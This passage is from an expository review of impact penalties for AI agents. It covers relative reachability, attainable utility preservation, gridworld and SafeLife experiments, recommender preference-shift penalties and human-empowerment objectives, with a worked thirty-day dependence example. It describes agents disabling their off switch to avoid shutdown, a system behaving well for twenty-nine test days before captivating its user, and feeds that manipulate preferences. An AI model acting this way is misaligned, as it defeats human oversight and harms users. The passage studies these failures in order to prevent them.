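The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal, and the denominator is the total ability the agent would have if it did nothing. Breaking a vase makes it harder to achieve every goal that involves the vase, and breaking a machine makes it harder to make anything the machine could produce. The designer's true goal, which nobody has written down correctly, is probably one of those affected. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore tend to stay able to pursue the right one once the designer has corrected its instructions.

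Attainable utility preservation penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent can't pursue any goal once it is off, so avoiding shutdown increases its abilities. If only losses counted, the agent could disable the switch without a penalty. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

The future-task method rewards the agent for what it could still do after the current task:

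$$\text{extra reward} = \beta D \sum_i p_i\, \gamma^{n_i}$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state. Task $i$ comes next with probability $p_i$, the agent would need $n_i$ steps to complete it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1 - \gamma$ before that. An agent that breaks a vase loses the reward for every future task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it.

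On its own, this reward brings back the incentive to interfere, since a customer who eats the sushi also makes some future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline, and they give credit for a future task only if both agents could complete it. The credit is $\gamma$ raised to the number of steps the slower agent needs. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent earns nothing by saving it. They prove that when nothing happens by chance, this method removes the incentive to interfere and creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

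Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the vase fall if the visitor was going to knock it over, but shouldn't break it in the other 90% of cases. To do this, the agent must know which case it is in, and the researchers don't see how it could know that outside a simulation.

### Experiments in small simulated worlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few squares. Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines, pairing each with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They used the best $\beta$ for each combination, averaged the results over 20 training runs, and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

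With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 in the sushi restaurant. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 on the rescued vase. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 in these two worlds, respectively, so the penalties caused these failures. In a third world, the agent had to push a box aside, either leaving it recoverable or jamming it in a corner. Unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline because it treated both moves as equally irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

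Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version passed every test. It left the box recoverable, didn't bump into a person, allowed itself to be switched off, didn't put the rescued vase back, and didn't stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. Changing one design choice at a time produced the expected failures. The version with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet, the one with the inaction baseline put the vase back, and the one that penalised only losses disabled its off switch. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, although none of them described the damage to avoid.

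The 2020 paper on future tasks included a puzzle with three coins to collect and three boxes in the way. With no extra reward, the agent jammed all three boxes. A reward for being able to return to the starting state made no difference, because picking up a coin is irreversible and the agent lost that reward whatever it did with the boxes. With an approximate version of the future-task reward, the agent caused about one side effect per game. In the sushi restaurant, the agent with this approximate reward interfered 0.64 times per game without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

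SafeLife, a harder test, builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) presented it in *SafeLife 1.0* as a benchmark for progress on side effects, which they called a large and unsolved problem.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal that they didn't choose by hand. They had an agent explore at random and trained a small neural network to compress what it saw into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent's task was to create or remove certain cells, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed existing green patterns, which the task reward ignored. The table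 compares the results with those from the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creating cells in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Removing cells in a static world | About 75% | About the same |
| Creating cells in a static world with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creating cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

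The researchers also tried a cruder penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. In two of the static worlds, it protected the green patterns better than attainable utility did, though the agent earned less reward. Where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing, perhaps because it was penalised for many changes it hadn't caused.

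These results were promising for a method that contained no description of the green patterns, but the researchers tested the agents in the same worlds where they had trained them. They also can't fully explain why one auxiliary goal was enough. They suspect that damage that interferes with one goal usually interferes with many others. Turner and colleagues mention recommenders radicalising their users as a side effect worth preventing, but these experiments couldn't test for that because green cells have no tastes or beliefs to change.

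### The thirty-day example with a penalty

Relative reachability can be worked out exactly for the invented woman and her AI assistant. As her usual self, she could end up in either of her two states, but once dependent, she can't go back. Without AI she would remain her usual self, so once she is dependent, the deviation without discounting is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(1 - 0,\, 0) + \max(1 - 1,\, 0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

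The penalty is therefore $\beta/2$ for each day's transition that counts. The supportive assistant never incurs it, because it leaves her as she was.

Suppose the system supports her at first and switches to captivation on day $k$. Her enjoyment over the month adds up to $212 - k$. With the inaction baseline, the penalty applies on day $k$ and every day after it, so the system's total is

$$212 - k - (31 - k)\,\frac{\beta}{2}$$

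Each day of delay loses one point of enjoyment and reduces the total penalty by $\beta/2$. If $\beta$ is below 2, delaying isn't worth it, and the system captivates her from the first day. If $\beta$ is between 2 and 4, it waits until the last day, when captivation brings 8 points instead of 6 and adds only one day's penalty. If $\beta$ is above 4, the system supports her for all thirty days.

The system captivates her on the last day because its calculation stops on day 30. She will still be dependent on day 31, but the system's total doesn't include that day. This also makes the system harder to test, because with $\beta$ at 3 it would behave perfectly for the first twenty-nine days.

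With the stepwise baseline, the penalty applies only on the day she becomes dependent. After that, she would be dependent even if the system did nothing, so her condition no longer counts as a deviation. The total becomes $212 - k - \beta/2$, so the system has no reason to delay. Captivation from day one is worth $211 - \beta/2$, compared with 180 for support, so $\beta$ must exceed 62 to prevent it. Inaction rollouts don't change this, because Krakovna and colleagues' version takes a weighted average over the simulated future, and that average is still one half.

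The gap widens with time. Over a year, captivation would earn 366 more points than support, so the stepwise baseline would need a $\beta$ above 732, while the threshold for the inaction baseline would still be 4. As in Carroll and colleagues' theorem, a one-time penalty can't offset a gain that grows every day. The stepwise baseline stops the agent from putting the vase back, but it also makes the penalty much weaker against a lasting change that keeps earning reward.

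### Can a measure of impact ignore what people value?

Lindner and colleagues doubt that impact penalties can work without a theory of what is good, though part of their appeal is that the designer doesn't seem to need one. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose between reactions with different waste products. If the penalty depends on the mass of waste, the system will prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting $\beta$ doesn't help, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one lets the toxic waste out. The penalty would also discourage good side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide for free, because they count as impact too.

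The best evidence on the other side is how well random goals worked in the experiments. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers a theoretical reason. It proves that if an agent doesn't know its true goal but will learn it later, its best policy until then balances the reward it expects to earn against its average ability to pursue the goals it might turn out to have. On this view, avoiding side effects means keeping options open until someone corrects the instructions.

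They tested this by giving agents a new goal after ten steps and repeating the test with 1,000 random goals. The agent trained with attainable utility preservation did better than an ordinary one for 78% of the goals in the gridworld with the box, but for only 49% in the gridworld with the person, and the researchers aren't sure why. When the new goal was the one the designers intended, which included a penalty for the side effect, the agent trained with attainable utility preservation did far better than the ordinary one in both gridworlds.

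Using their theorem still requires information about values, because someone has to say which goals are plausible and how likely each one is. Krakovna and colleagues also seem to accept that some information about values is needed. In their 2018 paper, they said that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback. In 2020 they suggested learning the probabilities of future tasks in the same way.

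If designers have to find out what people value anyway, they might as well put it straight into the reward. A defender of penalties can reply that a penalty may need less precise information. To protect a vase, the designer has to know that people would like to keep it, but doesn't have to know everything they might do with it. For the chemical plant, the designer needs to know only slightly more: which substances are toxic. How much information is enough probably depends on whether people agree about what counts as damage, and they agree more about toxic waste than about most things.

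### Setting the weight

The agent causes side effects if the penalty weight $\beta$ is too low and does nothing useful if $\beta$ is too high. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with $\beta$ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so it received a negative reward of $1 - \beta$ for succeeding. In SafeLife, as the researchers raised the penalty weight, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

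Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight $\beta$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is cautious, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be narrow. A designer who lowers $\beta$ in fixed steps could jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage.

In some environments, there may be no good value for the penalty's weight. Where small causes have large, unpredictable effects, almost anything the agent does will make the world differ from the baseline. An agent good enough at prediction might foresee that driving across town will alter the weather weeks later, and the penalty would count that as impact. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor solution, since it has to foresee harm to avoid it. Lindner and colleagues think it would be better to compare the probabilities of outcomes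 with and without the agent's action. Driving across town changes which days are rainy but hardly changes the chance of rain on any one of them. They knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty.

### Changes that the measure misses

Once the penalty is part of the reward, training also favours any way of changing the world that the measure doesn't register. In the off-switch experiment, for example, an agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch keeps the agent running indefinitely, which is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used. The penalty is only 1, rather than the 250 one would expect, because it compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch and stay on.

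Rollouts correct this by simulating a future in which the agent continues to do nothing. But Turner and colleagues' version looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, nine in these experiments, so an agent that can plan further ahead could cause damage that occurs later. The version by Krakovna and colleagues covers the whole future, but in their experiments it relied on a perfect model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Outside a gridworld, designers would have to use a learned model, and a capable agent might find actions whose effects the model gets wrong.

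The 2020 paper argues that capable systems will find the gaps in any list of forbidden side effects, so a general measure is safer. That seems right, since one measure can cover vases, boxes and green cells without naming them. But by the same argument, capable systems will find gaps in the measure too. The 2018 paper describes the behaviours it tested for as a bare minimum and doesn't claim a complete solution. Turner and colleagues added in 2022 that even a correct formula wouldn't tell us how to train a system that reliably acts on it.

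### Penalties and rules for language-model agents

The early methods required the designer to calculate reachability or to train a separate estimate for each auxiliary goal, which is hard to do for an agent that writes code or sends emails. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the goals with overseers. An overseer is anything that can give a proposed action a score, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety check. If $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a cautious default such as doing nothing or deferring to a human, the penalty for action $a$ is

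$$\Delta(s, a) = \sum_{i} \left|q_i(s, a) - q_i(s, a_0)\right|$$

The agent chooses the action that maximises its own score minus $\beta_t \Delta$. The penalty is large whenever the overseers' scores for an action differ a lot from their scores for the default, whether or not the overseers agree on what the agent should do.

This method also sets the weight automatically. After each action, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which records whether something bad happened, and updates the weight by

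$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 1, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one bad outcome. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed $\alpha$, even if the situations the agent meets are chosen to cause trouble, provided a high enough weight makes its behaviour safe. They report that the method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark built from games that present ethical choices, and that the rate of violations came close to the target.

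This improves on tuning the weight by hand, but it suits harms that are frequent, visible and small, because the weight rises only after something bad has happened and someone has noticed. In the thirty-day example, the woman rates her first captivating day at 8, so a loss based on her enjoyment would not register any harm, even though she is already permanently dependent by then.

Developers can also give a language model a rule in words. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant should avoid unauthorised side effects and favour approaches that are easy to reverse. A rule like this has no baseline, deviation measure or weight, and leaves the model to judge what counts as a side effect. That helps with the objection about values, because a language model has already learned that oxygen is harmless and that people dislike losing their files.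 But the rule provides no guarantee like Overman and Bayati's, and it cannot constrain a feed trained only to increase watch time.

Developers can test whether an agent follows such a rule, much as the gridworld researchers did. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that has to remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. A tester could give a language-model agent this task on a disposable computer, without mentioning the files, and count how many are missing afterwards. The test would detect only the kinds of damage its designers had thought to record, and a deleted file is much easier to record than a change in the person using the computer.

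## Can an impact penalty protect a person's mind?

A feed, a tutor or a therapy chatbot can't do its job without affecting its user, so a penalty for changing people has to distinguish the changes that make the service worthwhile from harmful ones. Some researchers compare a person's preferences with what they would have been without the system. Others protect what the person is able to do, regardless of their preferences.

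### Penalising shifts in a viewer's tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried the comparison on recommender feeds in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their model represents a viewer's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item as another list, $x_t$. Engagement is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is high when the item matches the viewer's tastes.

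A company can't see a viewer's current preferences, $u_t$. It has only a record of what it showed and what the viewer chose. The researchers train a neural network to infer the preferences from such records, using an assumed rule that turns preferences into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until its predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it offer items to the network, which simulates a choice. That choice is added to the history, and the cycle repeats. The company can then forecast how the recommender would change viewers' preferences before any real viewer uses it.

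The forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad, and the researchers don't try to define a bad one. They name some shifts they trust and treat distance from those as a warning. In one trusted case, viewers keep their initial preferences. In the other, their tastes develop as they would if the feed showed random items. The researchers call this the natural shift, and they use it as a rough stand-in for a person who could see everything on offer and choose freely. The distance is

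$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The distance from the safe preferences, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, is how much more the chosen items engage the viewer than they would have engaged someone with those preferences. The penalised recommender scores the items it gets people to choose by how engaging they are under the viewer's actual, initial and natural preferences, and maximises the sum of the three scores. Subtracting a third of the distance from the initial preferences and a third of the distance from the natural preferences from engagement would rank policies in the same way.

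The researchers tested this on simulated viewers whose tastes were represented by an angle, starting near 130°. The viewers drifted towards tastes that they expected the feed to serve well. They chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80° and especially near 270°, so a feed could gain engagement by moving them there. The table shows the three scores for recommenders that planned one step ahead and for those that planned many steps ahead.

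| Recommender | By actual tastes | By initial tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many steps, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many steps, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender moved its viewers toward similar tastes, and they ended up choosing things that would have had negative value under their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper calls this reduction slight. Few companies would agree, since a 0.53% rise in watch time is considered worth publishing in their industry.

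Those results come from a recommender that trained on the simulated viewers themselves, which a company couldn't safely do with real people. When the researchers trained it on the network's imitation of the viewers instead, the penalty worked almost as well. But the network overestimated the sum of the three scores for the unpenalised version, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The two figures were close for the penalised version, so the forecast was less accurate for the recommender that shifted people more. The network still ranked the two versions correctly.

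The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would have an incentive to shift people's preferences, and they say that not every real setting will create one. Real viewers' true preferences are also unknown, so the network can't be checked against them. In the model, a preference is whatever explains a person's next choice, which may have little to do with what they want from their life.

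That last limit matters a lot in the thirty-day example. Without AI the woman stays her usual self, so her initial and natural preferences are the same. Her usual self's enjoyment of a captivating day is 8, so thirty are worth 240 by her original tastes, compared with 180 for support. The three scores add up to 691 for captivation and 540 for support, so the penalty increases captivation's lead. If the two extra scores use her considered judgement, by which a captivating day is worth 2, the total for captivation falls to 331 and support scores higher. The method protects her only if the system can measure that judgement, and choices in a feed don't reveal it.

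Scoring events by what a person's earlier self wanted can even give a system a reason to change that person. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and once he was a poet he would hate it. If left alone, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so a system that scores events only by these natural preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. The combined objective from 2022 also counts his actual preferences, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

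### Capping influence, or forbidding it

A penalty puts a price on change, and a large enough gain will pay it. *Constructive Alignment*, the paper by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran that worried about short clips and attention spans, proposes a cap instead. A system may pursue someone's well-being only with policies that satisfy

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

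Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, or baseline. The distance $d$ compares the person's average preferences under the two policies. $B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the divergence at any one step. The reference policy might be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for an educational one.

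Suppose the distance between the woman's usual and dependent selves is 1. Each day of dependence then uses 1 of the budget, so a budget of 5 would let the system make her dependent for the last five days of the month. With $\delta_{\max}$ below 1, the system could never make her dependent, however much she enjoyed the result. A permanent change exhausts any fixed budget if the period is long enough. The rule is therefore strict about dependence, but a permanent new love of opera would use up the budget in the same way.

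The formula has two weaknesses as written. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but $\Delta(t)$ measures the distance from the reference at step $t$, not the change since the previous step. The rule therefore allows a sudden change within the limit but forbids a slow one that eventually exceeds it. The formula also compares averages. If a feed were equally likely to push a moderate voter to the far left or the far right, the average would stay the same, so the formula would record no influence even though the feed was certain to radicalise the voter. The paper offers the rule as a sketch for others to develop and reports no experiment.

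Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem with averages in an objective they call constrained real-time reward. The system still maximises real-time reward, but it may use only policies for which

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

The constraint requires every sequence of the person's cognitive states to be exactly as likely under the system's policy as under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, the policy of doing nothing. Within that limit, the system may please the person as they are at each moment, which seems reasonable once it can't gain by changing them.

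The rule works in the thirty-day example. Captivation changes the woman and support doesn't, so the system may choose only between support and no AI, and it chooses support. But this result depends on the assumption that support has no effect on her state of mind. In the general model, her cognitive state includes her beliefs and emotions, so a joke that cheers her up changes it, and a weather forecast that changes her plans may too. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the rule allows the system only to do nothing. A designer could relax the rule by tracking only some parts of the mind or by tolerating small differences, but would then have to decide which parts matter or how large a difference to allow.

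### Protecting what people can do

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the agent itself can still do. An agent can keep all its own options open while it takes away someone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, therefore add other agents' prospects to the reward. In the version closest to an impact penalty, the agent receives this when it finishes its task in state $s'$:

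$$\alpha_1 r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, \min\big(V(s'),\, V(s_0)\big)$$

$r_1$ is the ordinary reward, and $V(s')$ is the total reward that someone else can expect from state $s'$ onward. The agent may not know who will come after it or what they want, so the formula averages over several possible $V$, weighted by their probabilities $P(V)$. It takes the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value of the starting state, $V(s_0)$, so the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off and gains nothing for leaving them better off. The coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to theirs.

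The researchers also tested versions that give credit for helping. In one gridworld, two agents worked side by side, and each needed the only key to a factory. An agent that considered only its own score left with the key, scoring −24, while the other scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered its score by one point and raised the other agent's by 90, so even a small weight on the other agent's score ($\alpha_2$ above 1/90) was enough to make it return the key. When $\alpha_2$ was above 1, it let the other agent use the key first.

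This approach does well on the thirty-day example if $V$ describes the following month without AI. Her usual self can then expect 150 points and her dependent self 60. With $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma$ at 1, captivation scores $211 + 60\alpha_2$ and support scores $180 + 150\alpha_2$, so the system supports her once $\alpha_2$ is above about 0.34. But if $V$ describes a month with the captivating assistant, her usual self can expect 211 points and her dependent self 210, so the formula registers a loss of only one point. The formula therefore detects dependence only if $V$ measures how she would manage without the product.

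Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain realistic versions of $V$, and they note that different people's rewards may be on different scales. Protecting one person can also make things worse for another. In one of their illustrations, an agent that cares a lot about a gardener spends 50 points on a fence that forces a third agent to take a longer route.

A related line of work avoids scoring outcomes. In information theory, a person's empowerment is how strongly their actions determine what happens next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used this idea to train a coding assistant. They took programs that people had written, cut each one at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. The assistant learned to supply the longest stretch that was still predictable and then stop, leaving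 the next real decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the baseline, and participants accepted them 31% more often.

The result suggests that a system can help people without guessing their goals or collecting their approval. But it comes from a small study of programming, where routine work is easy to separate from decisions. The training objective also has no term for how the assistant affects the programmer. Someone who stops writing routine code may forget how, and would then have less control than before whenever the assistant was unavailable.

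Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by the goals a person could attain. They develop an approach that also appears in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which relates power to the ability to bring about whatever conditions someone might happen to want. With the parameter value they recommend, a person's power in state $s$ is

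$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^2$$

$C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would attain goal $g$ if they had it, discounted for any delay. Someone who is certain to attain whichever of eight goals they choose has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so four goals with a 50% chance of success each together give 0 bits, while two certain goals give 1 bit. The system never estimates what the person wants. When there are several people, the full objective gives more weight to those with less power.

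The probabilities depend on a model of how people really behave, including their limitations, so the measure is useful for assessing dependence. Suppose that the woman could spend an evening in any of eight ways and, as her usual self, would manage whichever she chose. Once she is dependent, she succeeds only half the time when she sets out to do something else, because she ends up with the assistant. Her power falls from 3 bits to 1, although nobody is physically stopping her.

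Heitzig and Potham argue that a system with this objective would tend to avoid irreversible changes and accept correction. They hope a system could be both safe and useful without knowing anyone's actual goals, and call this a working hypothesis. The paper is theoretical and leaves practical tests to a companion paper.

### Can helping people get what they want reduce their options?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even a truthful system that faithfully serves people's intentions will gradually take away their control. People's intentions respond to their surroundings, which increasingly include AI systems. A system that seeks approval will tend to simplify what people want, because that is often easier than solving hard problems for them. People may not notice, because they can still feel in control after losing it, so their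 approval doesn't show that they have kept their options.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that freedom has to be a separate goal because the system can alter people's intentions. This is their answer to the objection that people intend to keep their freedom, so a system that served their intentions properly would preserve it. The answer is a good one when the intention to stay free could itself fade.

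The researchers illustrate the argument with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally rewarding on average. When only random events affect how much the person values each option, the person keeps choosing all four over 10,000 choices. They then add an AI system that recommends whichever option seems most valuable and slightly raises the person's valuation of it. Each nudge is only 1/200 as large as the random influences, but the person ends up choosing one option almost exclusively. A system that knows only the person's initial values narrows their choices less, and a hard limit on how far the AI system can shift a valuation preserves the variety.

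The simulation shows how a small influence can accumulate when it always reinforces itself. It doesn't show that real assistants work this way, because the researchers built in the rule that recommending an option makes it more valuable. The other three options remain available, and the person earns more reward than before. Someone who cares only about satisfying preferences could call that a success. Calling it harm requires valuing, for its own sake, a wide range of options that the person would seriously consider.

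Mitelut and colleagues propose a penalty for lost options. After each action, the system adds up the value $f(g_i)$ of each goal $i$, which takes into account how well the person could achieve it. Before adding, it multiplies any value that has fallen by a factor $\zeta_i$. This is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from making up for the complete loss of another. But if a goal that has become unattainable is worth zero, multiplying it by $\zeta_i$ still gives zero, so the formula adds no penalty in the case it was designed for. A penalty on the size of the fall would work better, and would be similar to relative reachability, with a person's goals in place of states of the world. As a practical shortcut, the researchers suggest checking each action against basic human rights. That might stop a system from imprisoning people, but it probably wouldn't catch a feed that made them find everything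 else boring.

### How far apart are two states of mind?

There is no agreed unit for the distance between two sets of preferences. The month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots measured separation distress, interest in AI companionship and beliefs about AI consciousness, each on its own scale. To combine them into one distance, someone has to decide how much weight to give beliefs about AI consciousness relative to separation distress.

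*Constructive Alignment* lists several possible distances and doesn't choose between them. If preferences are a list of numbers, the designer can use ordinary geometric distance, but the result depends on how the list divides up the mind. If a company describes musical taste with fifty numbers and attachment to family with one, its measure will mostly track musical taste. The designer could instead compare the choices a person would make in a standard situation, but that measure wouldn't distinguish a man who stays in every evening because he is content from one who stays in because he has given up.

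The distance in the 2022 recommender study has a different limitation, because it measures preferences only through the items people choose. If a feed shows someone nothing but cookery videos, which they have always liked, the distance stays at zero even if they have lost all interest in politics or in their friends. A penalty on this distance would not discourage a system from causing such changes to raise engagement.

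Measures of power avoid comparing minds, but they depend on what counts as a goal. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires the measure to treat all goals alike. Suppose a list contains a hundred dinners and one entry for keeping a friend, and the person can certainly achieve all of them. Losing the friend would reduce the person's power by about 0.014 bits, the same as losing one of the dinners. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the goals from what language models have learned about people in general. That would make the list less arbitrary, but the result would still depend on how finely the model divided dinners and friendships into separate goals.

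### What would the person be like without the AI?

These methods also need a baseline, and most use either the person's starting point or what would have happened without the system. For someone who is ill, what would have happened is often continued illness. The patients with brain implants for depression would have stayed depressed without them, so remission is a large departure from the baseline. Or suppose an isolated man has a 30% chance of becoming depressed this year if nobody intervenes. Constrained real-time reward requires that chance to stay at exactly 30%, so a chatbot that reduced it to 20% would break the rule, as would one that raised it to 40%.

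Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention isn't good enough when someone's current course includes addiction, discrimination or violence, and that preserving a person's agency may then require intervening. Their framework allows a different reference, such as the human tutor, but someone still has to make the difficult decision of which reference to use. A lonely teenager would develop differently with a close friend, a therapist or a strict aunt, and a company could make its chatbot look harmless by choosing whichever reference its product most resembles.

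People also come to a new system already shaped by old ones. If years on one feed have given someone a taste for conspiracy videos, their initial preferences include that taste, and a new feed would be penalised for helping them lose it. If the new feed did nothing, they might go back to the old one.

The random recommender in the 2022 study avoids using anyone's current tastes as the standard, but random content isn't neutral either. The recommender draws from whatever people have uploaded, so it would show a recovering gambler betting videos in proportion to their supply. In the simulation, the tastes of viewers who saw random items still drifted, in the opposite direction from those of viewers who used the unpenalised recommenders. Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as one reference among several. They expect any such list of references to be incomplete, and so to penalise some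 harmless systems.

Comparing a patient's abilities with their starting point has one advantage, because it gives a system a reason to prevent a decline that would have happened anyway. In the sushi restaurant, the same kind of comparison gave the robot a bad reason to stop the customer from eating. Here, it could lead a system to stop an old man from climbing the hills he loves, since a fall would reduce his abilities more than a quiet life at home would.

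### Changes that last and do good

If the assistant in the thirty-day example were a therapist who had cured the woman of a phobia, her second state would be "recovered" instead of "dependent". There would still be two states and a one-way step between them, so relative reachability would still give a deviation of one half. The distance in the bounded-influence rule would also be the same, and constrained real-time reward would forbid the cure outright.

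The designer can't solve this by adjusting the penalty weight $\beta$. Suppose the cure raises her enjoyment by half a point a day, while captivation raises it by about one. Both changes incur the same penalty, so any weight heavy enough to prevent captivation will also prevent the cure. A lighter weight allows either both or only captivation. The choice between them still depends on enjoyment, the target that needed correcting.

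Learning is also hard to undo. Someone who has learned to read can't look at a sign and see only shapes, and someone who has understood a proof can't easily go back to finding it baffling. Much therapy aims for changes that last after the sessions end. A rule against lasting change would favour a chatbot that soothes someone every evening over one that helps them stop needing it.

Measures of ability do better on this test. Heitzig and Potham's measure rises when the woman recovers from a phobia, because she can do more, and falls when she becomes dependent, because she can do less. The loss-only reward of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues penalises dependence but not recovery, provided it judges her prospects without the assistant. These measures succeed because they include information about a change's consequences, which the bare structure of states and transitions leaves out.

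But some good changes reduce what a person can do. Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and a gambler may ask a casino to turn him away. Each gives up an option to secure something that matters more. Under a measure that treats all goals alike, the refusals might be acceptable if better health put enough other goals within reach, or they might count as lost power. The result would depend on the list of goals, not on Alice's reason for asking.

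Other changes do harm without reducing anyone's abilities. Bob can still do everything he could do before his conversion. He could avoid conspiracy theories, but he no longer wants to. *Constructive Alignment* has a separate rule that might help him, which forbids a system from increasing factual error in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. Promoting most conspiracy theories would break this rule. It covers factual errors, not moral disagreements, and the paper advises caution where the evidence is uncertain.

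A rule about abilities and a rule about false beliefs would together cover much of what people fear from these systems, without hindering a good teacher. But they would miss a case where a feed makes someone easier to please, so that she enjoys things that used to bore her, yet she believes nothing false and can still do whatever she sets out to do. Some people would be glad of that change and others would be appalled, so the system would have to ask her how she feels about it, preferably before changing her tastes.

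## Can a system be built with no incentive to change people?

An impact penalty reduces a system's reward for changing someone, but the system may still do so if it gains more than it loses. Some researchers instead try to design the objective so that the system gains no reward from changing the person. The designer then doesn't have to measure the distance between two states of mind or decide what anyone ought to want.

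### Blocking the path through the person

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to rank political beliefs in a reward function. But leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change them, because a feed can still gain clicks by doing so.

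To find such gains, they draw a causal influence diagram, a tool that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used to read an agent's incentives off a graph. The diagram has nodes for the system's action, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, and arrows that show what affects what. The system can have an incentive to control something only if arrows lead from the action to that thing and on to the reward. In a feed, they lead there by two routes:

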